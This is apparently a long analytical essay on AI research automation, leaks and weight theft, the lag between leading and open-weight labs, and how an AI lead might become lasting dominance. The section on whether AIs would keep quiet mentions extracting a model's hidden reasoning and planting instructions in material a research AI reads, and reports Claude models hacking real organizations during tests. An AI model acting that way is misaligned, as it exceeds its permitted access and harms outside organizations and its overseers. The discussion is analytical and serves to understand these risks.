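MiniMax comes closest to automating its research this way. It reports that its M2.7 model can handle 30% to 50% of its reinforcement learning team's workflow. The model reviews earlier research, starts experiments, reads the logs and fixes bugs, and people step in for important decisions. If M2.7 did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because experiments still take time to run and people have to check the results.

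MiniMax also let M2.7 improve the software that another model used for programming. Over more than 100 rounds without human help, M2.7 raised performance on the company's internal tests by 30%. Its changes included better settings and a way to detect when the model was stuck in a loop. These are useful engineering improvements, but not a new way to train AI.

Moonshot reports that late in Kimi K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Faster kernels get more work out of the same hardware, so this help is especially valuable to a company that can't buy all the chips it wants. But Moonshot does not say how much time the model saved.

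All of this is promotional material, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that followers can get some speed-up before they have access to the leader's best model. We don't know whether their speed-up is anywhere near the 1.7 times that METR's figures imply for Anthropic.

### Keeping future models inside

More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Axios in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. One idea is to let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

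The debate is about safety, but followers would lose access to the models whatever the reason for keeping them internal. Neither company has said it will keep its models internal. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Two weeks before the report, Anthropic had made Fable 5.2 available to all users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Some employees also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, which would push the companies toward releasing their models.

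If both companies and Google held back their best models, followers would have to rely on open-weight models and their own. Those are already behind the best public models, and must be further behind the unreleased ones. The followers' research would continue, but with less capable help. Some insiders want to go further and stop training new models. A leader that did so would give followers time to catch up, even if it never released another model.

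## Would replacing human researchers stop knowledge from spreading?

Replacing human researchers would close one of the main routes by which ideas spread between AI developers, but others would stay open and theft could become more damaging. Even when a company keeps its best model in-house, employees who know how it works can take that knowledge to a rival. An AI doing the same research couldn't leave for another company, but a thief who copied it would get the skills of the whole research staff at once.

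### How ideas move between labs now

Unpublished ideas probably spread mostly when people change jobs. At least 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went straight to a competitor (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI), according to figures from the data firm Zeki that Fortune (2026) published. DeepMind was hiring about 2 people for each one who left, down from 12 in 2023. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

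Much of this movement has favored Anthropic. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million professionals, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse (Fortune, 2025). So job changes can strengthen a leader as well as weaken it. But even one person who leaves can give a rival an idea, and Anthropic itself had lost a fifth of the people it hired over the previous two years.

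Several of Anthropic's founders worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before leaving to start the company, and they built Claude in much the same way, by training ever larger language models. OpenAI had already published the main results, but papers leave out many of the practical details that their authors know. Documented cases of a named person bringing a secret method to a new employer are hard to find, since neither employer has much reason to talk about it.

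Founders also move between companies. Lilian Weng left OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines. In July 2026 she announced that she was leaving the start-up, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. The same month, Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to OpenAI, and the Nobel Prize winner John Jumper to Anthropic.

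Companies now publish less of what would help a competitor. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* says DeepMind has tightened its rules on commercially sensitive papers. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report were another sign of this secrecy. Developers still announce results, and outsiders can also learn about them from their recruitment. Lambert interviewed Denain in September, partly about what Chinese developers' job postings reveal about their labs.

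Few of these job changes take knowledge directly to China. Fortune (2026) noted in January that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do not compete with American companies for the same staff. In one alleged exception, the Department of Justice charged a Google engineer in 2024 with copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies. But automating research would probably widen the gaps between American companies more than the gap between the United States and China.

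### Nobody left to hire or bribe

Kokotajlo thinks leaks and spying would decline sharply once AIs do the research. In the exchange with Davidson about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, he imagined a developer at least a few months ahead in an intelligence explosion. No human would need to know its important secrets, so a rival would have nobody to hire or bribe, and a human spy could not join a research staff made up of AIs. Kokotajlo also expected the developer to have little trouble stopping its AIs from leaking, and thought rivals with weaker AI would find the developer much harder to hack.

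Kokotajlo had been less sure in 2019, when he wrote that AI might make spying either easier or harder and wanted someone to study the question in depth. In the comments on his 2021 correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he agreed with a reader that slow leaks would help a leader when technology speeds up. But he did not know whether they would help enough to offset how a lead in time shrinks when everyone's research gets faster.

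Davidson accepted that spying and successful hacks would become rarer once AIs replaced human researchers. But he guessed that both account for only a small part of how technology spreads.

### Who would still know the secrets?

So far, the number of people who could leak information has been growing. According to Business Report, research and engineering staff have grown since 2022 by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. At 152% a year, a staff grows about fortyfold in four years. Kokotajlo was describing a later stage, so these figures don't refute him. But if the growth continues, companies will reach that stage with more people than ever who know how their models work. A researcher replaced by an AI could immediately take up-to-date knowledge to a rival.

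Reducing the number of people with access could make leaks much less likely, even if some people still had it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others.

| People who know the secret | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 20 | 2% |

But a spy agency could concentrate on the few people who remained. If it raised each person's chance of leaking to one in 50, the chance that at least one of 20 people leaked would be 33%.

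Some people would almost certainly still be involved. Executives would decide what the AIs work on, investors would want evidence before paying for more chips, and safety staff and regulators would need to check what the company was building. These people would still talk to each other, and what they said could still be useful to spies.

A criminal case involving OpenAI shows how valuable such conversations could be. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people in that room often discussed proprietary research, product plans and technical progress. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that government officials attended some of the meetings.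 Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit the engineer to an AI venture, but they have not said what the recordings were for.

OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Prosecutors later alleged that he had uploaded files and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). The defense says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in November (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bugging Case*, 2026). Prosecutors object that nobody should assume their investigation is over.

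If AIs had replaced every researcher at OpenAI, there would still have been people in that room, but they might have had less to give away. An executive who has never studied an algorithm cannot explain it to a rival, but could still reveal that an approach works, which can save the rival a lot of wasted effort. An executive might also be able to ask the AIs for a clear summary of everything they had discovered. Today's researchers mostly know only their own projects, so a disloyal supervisor at an automated lab could do more damage than a disloyal researcher does now, unless the company strictly limited what each person could ask.

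### Would the AIs keep quiet?

AI researchers would have real advantages over human staff in keeping secrets, because they have no careers to advance by changing employers and their developer can cut them off from the outside world. But Kokotajlo seems too confident that AI leaks would be easy to stop.

Outsiders can sometimes trick a model into revealing what it should hide. OpenAI reported a 0.2% success rate for extracting GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden reasoning. Even at that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. A research AI that never talks to customers is much less exposed, but it still has to read outside material such as papers, code and data, where an attacker could plant instructions.

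Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. When a rival bribes one human researcher, the others may still be loyal, but a trick that works on one automated researcher might work on every copy.

An AI might also break its limits without anyone trying to trick it. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked real organizations in three incidents during the company's own tests. If a developer cannot fully control where its AIs go on the internet, it cannot be sure that they will never leak a secret. Cutting off internet access would remove most of this risk but would hinder the research somewhat.

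### What products give away

Even a lab with no leaks would reveal a good deal by selling its products. Davidson's example was o1, the reasoning model OpenAI announced in 2024. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, but it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to think with. Davidson thought that this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. An AI-run lab would give rivals similar clues unless it stopped selling or publicizing its best products.

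Kokotajlo replied that copying takes time. If a leader were progressing at 100 times the normal pace, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart a new product and work out how to make it. If they took a year, the leader would meanwhile have made a century's worth of normal progress, and the copy would be far out of date.

Davidson asked why copying wouldn't speed up too, since a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might go almost 100 times faster if both sides had equally good AI, but was imagining a follower whose AI was well behind. If that AI made copying ten times faster, a year of copying would shrink to about five weeks, but the leader would still make ten years' worth of progress in that time. Davidson then agreed that copying could plausibly be too slow in an explosion like the one in AI 2027.

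Copying still works at the present pace of progress. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a follower that needs six months to copy an idea falls behind on it by only as much progress as Anthropic used to make in a year. The delay would strongly protect the leader only if progress became far faster than it is now.

### A research team in one file

Automation would also give thieves a much better target. A rival that hires ten people from a staff of 1,000 gets 1% of the team, and each of the ten understands only part of the work. If an AI did the research, a thief who stole its weights would get all of its skill and could run as many copies as the thief's chips allowed. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte drive.

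Automated researchers would probably write down most of what the lab learned that their weights did not contain. People work out many ideas in conversations that nobody records, whereas AIs that work together through text leave a log. A thief who took both the weights and the logs would get the researchers themselves and a record of their work.

However, a company can guard one set of weights more closely than it can guard what thousands of people remember. Very few people would need direct access to the weights, and the company could restrict how much data leaves the computers that hold them. Automation may therefore make serious leaks less common but more damaging.

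Anthropic's defenses were partly tested in October 2026. AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, got into some of Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary reports Cathedral's claim that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached model weights, source code or customer conversations.

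The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings mean for national security and of not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic also says its monitoring noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the same flaws, according to Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026).

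The break-in is some evidence against Kokotajlo's view that an AI leader would be hard to hack. Anthropic had some of the world's best models, and a small company still got in quickly. But Kokotajlo had a much larger lead in mind, and the most valuable files seem to have been safe. Cathedral's agents were testing Anthropic's security, whereas a government that wanted the weights could spend far longer trying and would not report what it found.

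### What is a stolen model worth?

Running a stolen model takes chips, but a small company could rent enough of them for a model like Kimi K3. That might be enough to use a model for hacking or to study how it behaves, but not to compete with its developer in research.

Suppose a follower is 12 months behind, has a tenth of the leader's chips, and steals the leader's newest model the day it is finished. The follower can run a tenth as many automated researchers and experiments, so it puts in a tenth of the effort. If each doubling of effort makes progress about 40% faster, the follower will move about a third as fast as the leader. A year later, it will be about eight months behind. Without the theft, it would have been about 20 months behind, assuming it still moved at a third of the leader's speed.

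One theft can erase a lead, but the lead can grow back if the follower is short of chips. Repeated thefts would be much worse for the leader. If a spy could steal each new model within two months of its completion, the follower would never be much more than two months behind the latest finished model, however few chips it had. The follower would be in nearly the same position as a customer of a company that released every model after two months, except that it could remove the safeguards and would have to supply its own chips.

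A stolen model becomes outdated sooner when progress is faster. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's latest software would be compared with the stolen copy. The nine-day doubling time follows from Davidson's estimate for an explosion like the one in AI 2027.

| Efficiency doubles every | Copy is two months old | Copy is six months old |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
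| One month | 4 times | 64 times |
| Nine days | About 100 times | About 1 million times |

The same table roughly applies to what a departing researcher remembers. At a six-month doubling time, someone who left half a year ago still has a lot of useful knowledge. At a nine-day doubling time, knowledge that old would be nearly worthless for matching the leader, although it could still help a follower that was further behind.

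If software progress eventually levels off, a model stolen near that limit would hardly become outdated, so the leader would have to keep its model weights secure long after the fastest progress had ended.

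## Have gaps between leaders and followers widened?

Measured in months, followers are about as far behind in late 2026 as they were a year earlier. The best open-weight models trail the public frontier by roughly two to six months on broad tests, and perhaps by eight to ten on tests whose questions developers cannot see in advance. But the frontier now moves a little faster, so the same number of months means a larger difference in capability. The gap may also have widened more than public models show, because leading developers keep some models to themselves.

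### What compounding predicts

METR estimates that the acceleration at Anthropic began in about October 2025, and its figures imply that AI alone made progress there 1.7 times as fast. If a follower was four months behind at that point, its lag 14 months later, in December 2026, would depend on who else got the speed-up.

| Who gets the speed-up | Lag in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only the leader | 8 months |
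| The follower too, four months later | 4 months |
| Both on the same day | 2.4 months |

If leads compound as Anthropic describes, the lag should be closer to the top row than to the others. With a speed-up of 1.4, METR's figure for all developers together, the top row would be about seven months. So the prediction to test is that lags have roughly doubled since late 2025.

### Looking back and waiting

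Analysts usually measure a lag by looking back from the follower's latest model to when the leader first had one as capable, because they would have to wait or forecast to learn when the follower will match the leader's best model.

If only the leader has sped up, the look-back lag is shorter than the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current position at its own pace. In the top row of the table, the look-back lag is eight months, but the follower would need almost 14. A sudden jump by the leader doesn't change the look-back lag, however large the jump is. scaling01 found that Claude Mythos Preview had no effect on the look-back lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3, because K3 was far below its level.

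The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until it releases a better one. If a follower releases a model every six months, and each is three months behind when it comes out, the lag ranges from three to nine months and averages six.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how far apart these answers can be. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag from the release of the first public model with an equal score, Claude Fable 5.1, to November 4, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. That lag was 64 days, and by December 3 it had grown to 93. But K3.1 Pro had also passed Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, so we can also ask how long followers took to reach that level.

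| Start of the clock | Time until November 4 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff have Mythos Preview (February 24) | 8.3 months |
| Selected partners get it (April 7) | 6.9 months |
| The public gets Fable 5 (June 9) | 4.9 months |
| The public gets Fable 5.1, K3.1 Pro's equal (September 1) | 2.1 months |

Another open-weight model may have passed Fable 5 first, so the top three figures are upper limits.

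In July, scaling01 extrapolated from recent trends and expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's April launch, and Chinese developers as a group to take about 11 months. Moonshot took less than seven months on the index Raschka used. But scaling01's forecast was for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Chinese models have tended to do worse.

### The estimates

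Epoch AI has twice measured the lag of open-weight models on the ECI. In October 2025, it found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months. The increase is much smaller than the uncertainty, and the methods differ. The first estimate averages how much later open-weight models reached each level of capability, while the second averages the lag over days.

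The 2026 figure also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). On a strict reading, K2.6 was five months behind at release. But the scores are uncertain by several points, so a more lenient rule might count K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro and give a shorter lag. If Epoch AI required an open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

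The gap is probably closer to six months. Over the same period, the best closed models scored 8 points higher on average than the best open-weight ones. Leading models had been gaining about 15 points a year since April 2024, so 8 points is a little over six months of progress.

Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This is twice the lag for open-weight models over nearly the same period, even though almost all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. The Chinese figure is probably higher because it uses a stricter rule for catching up and excludes Meta's Llama models, which were open-weight but American. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for longer than any other model (Epoch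 AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)), so much of that lag built up while the frontier was hardly advancing.

The Chinese series ends too early to test the prediction. An estimate by scaling01 for Kimi K3 extends the series to July 2026, with a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. A line fitted through several Chinese releases gave a lag of about six months.

One analysis from spring 2026 uses 17 separate benchmarks instead of a combined index. For each benchmark, it measures how long after a closed model first passes a given score, such as 50%, an open-weight model does the same. Across about 110 of these measurements, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are at least partly secret. In both groups the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and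 has grown since.

Raschka's measurements show the lag of Chinese models shrinking rather than growing. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, so the decline may be partly a result of starting the series with R1.

In September 2026, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the lag at 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's.

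### A test case in hacking

Hacking is a good area to check for a widening gap between leaders and followers because one leader made a large jump there. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If a large lead helps the leader stay ahead, followers should have struggled to catch up.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested both frontier and open-weight models for several years. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.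 GLM-5.2 kept pace with the same Claude model as far as step 11, then stalled.

AISI warned that this result did not show whether open-weight models would match the big jumps of that spring. They had done so by September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the kind Mythos Preview had introduced five months before. They also cite CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, which judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

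In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, though neither could complete the hardest one. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3's hacking ability at the level of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. This lag looks longer than AISI's estimate because it is measured to mid-October, although Z.AI announced the model in August. Measured to the announcement, the lag would have been about four or five months, well within AISI's range.

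The table collects the estimates.

| Source | Period or date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI, averaged over score levels | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, ECI, averaged over days | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | About 110 score thresholds | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
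| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI, averaged over days | 4, or 6 by a strict rule |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, METR task lengths | 4.4 |
| Raschka | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, Artificial Analysis index | 2.1 |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–10 |
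| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking version of the ECI | 6–7 |

### Why the figures disagree

The choice of index affects the measured lag most. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, about a third of its lag on the ECI. scaling01 points out that 58% of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Chinese models are strong. The ECI gives more credit for doing well on hard benchmarks. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, which also gives shorter lags than the ECI in most cases. The exception is Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka puts 71 days behind, while Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model of the time.

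The better index depends on the purpose. A company buying a coding agent should care more about agent tasks than difficult mathematics. For self-improvement, the most relevant test would be how well models do research, and no lag estimate measures that directly.

Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more, because their models tend to do worse on private tests. The 17-benchmark analysis is consistent with this, as it found lags almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro solved 46% of the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, while GPT-5.5, released one day earlier, solved 79%.

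Some of that difference may come from how the models are tested. To keep their questions secret, the people who run private benchmarks often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI has also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a supposedly private set of mathematics problems, which could raise the closed models' scores. Both effects could make the eight-to-ten-month figure too high. But the gap also seems large in real work. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, the kind that the leading closed models did best (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*).

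Tuning models to public benchmarks probably doesn't explain the trend, because the lag of open-weight models has changed in much the same way on public and private benchmarks. If their developers had merely become better at gaming public tests, the lag would have shrunk on public benchmarks while growing on private ones.

Lags also vary by skill. Open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The best closed model's score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag means a large difference in ability.

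The disagreements also arise because benchmarks saturate, meaning that most models get nearly everything right. Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, try to avoid this by using different benchmarks for the eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They found that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved with each new era. In their account, a leading lab jumps ahead with a new approach, then the others work out what it did and close the gap.

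This does not necessarily contradict the growing lag on the 17 benchmarks, because the two analyses measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match the model that opened an era, and by then the leader may have moved well beyond that model. With only three eras, the catch-up time could halve only twice, which is thin evidence for a rule.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

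These estimates all leave out the time a leading developer has a model before anyone outside can use it. Followers also have their models before release, but seemingly for less time, so the true lag is probably longer than the measured one. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn about this. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public could use an equally good model. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for as long before its release, K3.1 Pro's true lag was about 170 days rather than 64.

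Holding models back before release makes the lag longer, but it hides a widening gap only if leaders now do so for longer than they used to. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it 117 days later, although the released version may not have been the one it announced. That delay was slightly longer than the wait for a model like Mythos Preview, so there is little sign that leaders were holding models back for longer by mid-2026.

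It may have grown since then, given the much stronger unreleased models that Axios reported in November. Leading developers would have to be holding their models back about four months longer than in 2025 to hide the doubling expected if only leaders sped up. That is quite possible, and outsiders cannot currently check.

Models with equal scores can also differ in efficiency. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), and scaling01 infers from a remark by another company's chief executive that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has only about 1.5 trillion. If so, Moonshot needed a much larger model to get similar results, and Anthropic's lead in algorithms is bigger than the scores suggest. But larger models are not always more expensive to use, because many run only some of their parameters at a time. In AISI's hacking tests, a long run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at list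 prices, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Prices also include profit, so neither parameter counts nor prices settle how efficient each side's models are.

### Between the American labs

The leading American labs are closer to one another than open-weight developers are to them. Between 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each fell about six or seven months behind the trend of the best models at some point, then recovered. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Google reached 166 about six weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did.

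OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic by October, although earlier trends suggested Anthropic might pull further ahead. In July, scaling01's trend lines showed Anthropic gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gaining 14. At the higher rate, Anthropic would have extended its lead by almost three points by October. METR may well be right that Anthropic's progress has almost doubled in speed, but if so, OpenAI's must have sped up too.

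Meta nearly caught up with the leading AI models in a few months. In February 2026, its best model was more than 19 months behind the trend. In April, it released Muse Spark, which scored 155 in Epoch AI's data, a score the best models had first passed only two months earlier. This is only one index, and Meta may have tuned the model to its benchmarks. Still, Meta, which has computing power equivalent to about a million H100s, seems to have closed most of that gap with one release. That would have been very difficult if the leaders' advantage had been compounding strongly.

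Chips alone are not enough, however. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI computing power, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026. That put it about three months behind Moonshot, which has far fewer chips.

### Has anything widened since late 2025?

Estimates made with different methods cannot show a trend, so the best evidence comes from groups that measured the lag both before and after late 2025. None of them found that it had come close to doubling. In Raschka's data, Moonshot's two Kimi models were closer to the frontier at release in 2026 than DeepSeek-R1 was in January 2025, though Amazon's Ergo was further behind. The lag AISI measured in hacking shrank and then held steady. The lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models grew by half a month, which could easily be noise.

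The 17-benchmark analysis is the strongest evidence of widening, but the widening began in early 2025, well before the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. R1 was also an unusually quick response to OpenAI's first reasoning model, so almost any later lag would look long by comparison.

The lag in months has therefore probably stayed about the same, give or take two months. That counts against the idea that only the leaders have sped up. Compounding could still be happening, because two developers improving themselves along the same curve would also stay a constant time apart. The leaders may also have a speed-up of their own that followers are offsetting for now, for example by distilling the leaders' models.

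Another year of data would make the test much stronger. If only the leader had the 1.7-fold speed-up, a four-month lag in October 2025 would grow to about 13 months by December 2027. Every method in the table would probably detect an increase that large.

### A steady lag, a larger gap

A follower that stays the same number of months behind still loses ground in capability when progress speeds up. The best public score on the ECI rose from about 150 in October 2025 to 169 a year later, a gain of about 19 points, compared with about 15 points a year before then. This widened the gap implied by a six-month lag from about 7.5 points to about 9.5.

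Epoch AI's measurements are consistent with this but too imprecise to confirm it. The average gap between open-weight and closed models was 7 points (interval 0 to 14) up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026.

The effect is modest so far because the public frontier has sped up by only about a quarter. If it moved at 1.9 times its old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic's models, a six-month lag would mean a gap of about 14 points. That is more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

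## When would an AI lead become lasting dominance?

A lead of a few months would become lasting dominance only if the leader used it to gain something followers could not copy later, such as most of the world's industry or the power to stop rival projects. Better AI alone would not be enough, because followers would eventually match it. To outbuild everyone else in six months, a company or a small country would have to double its factories and robots about once a month, and most estimates of the doubling time are closer to a year. Outbuilding the rest of the world would be much easier for a large alliance.

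### The RAND model

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND, modeled when a temporary AI lead would turn into permanent economic superiority. The model compares a leading economy with a following one and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the first two gaps change like this:

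growth of quality gap = a × quality gap + b × usage gap

growth of usage gap = c × quality gap + d × usage gap

If a is negative, followers copy fast enough to shrink the quality gap, and if it is positive, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap widens by itself. b measures how much developers learn from wider use, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. d is always negative because followers gradually adopt AI too.

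The follower catches up if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c. Suppose copying and adoption would each close a gap by 20% a year on their own, so a and d are both −0.2 and a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b × c is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, b × c is 0.09 and the leader pulls away permanently, even though its AI does not speed up AI research. If a is positive, the leader always pulls away.

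Scarce hardware adds another feedback loop. A richer leader can buy more chips, use more AI, learn more from that use and become richer still. A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader's position as well as slow its progress.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in about a fifth the gap closed. But the overall result depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, −0.30 to 0.50, which made *a* positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the rest.

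The top of that range is partly a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts toward the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the extra progress survives as a gap after followers have copied what they can. People disagree about how much would survive copying. The model also holds one parameter fixed for 20 years, whereas a software explosion would slow down as it neared a limit and let followers catch up. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off, though perhaps at a very large size.

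The length of the head start mattered less than these feedbacks. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, while the share in which the follower caught up stayed near 20%. In this model, then, a three-month lead can be enough to produce a 100-fold gap. But even when AI advances sped up further AI research, the gap took about ten years on average to get that large, which would give the follower a long time to respond.

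Sytsma tested two responses, each starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The table shows how often a medium-strength version of each prevented a 100-fold gap.

| Follower's response | If AI research feeds on itself | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the leader's chips and hardware supplies | 6% | 68% |
| Restrict where the leader's AI can spread | 1% | 14% |

A strong version of the first response prevented about a quarter of the self-feeding cases when it began early, but only 12% when the follower waited for the fivefold gap. But a follower could restrict the leader's hardware only if the leader depended on supplies that the follower or its allies controlled.

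The model leaves out trade between the two economies, military action and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI. It also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. Sytsma adds that a huge economic advantage does not necessarily let a country coerce others.

### Could one country produce 99% of everything?

Davidson's essay for Forethought shows how an ordinary economic lead could become overwhelming. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the smaller one is 14 years behind. If AI then speeds up both along the same path until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lag amounts to seven doublings. The larger economy is then 128 times the size of the smaller one and produces more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

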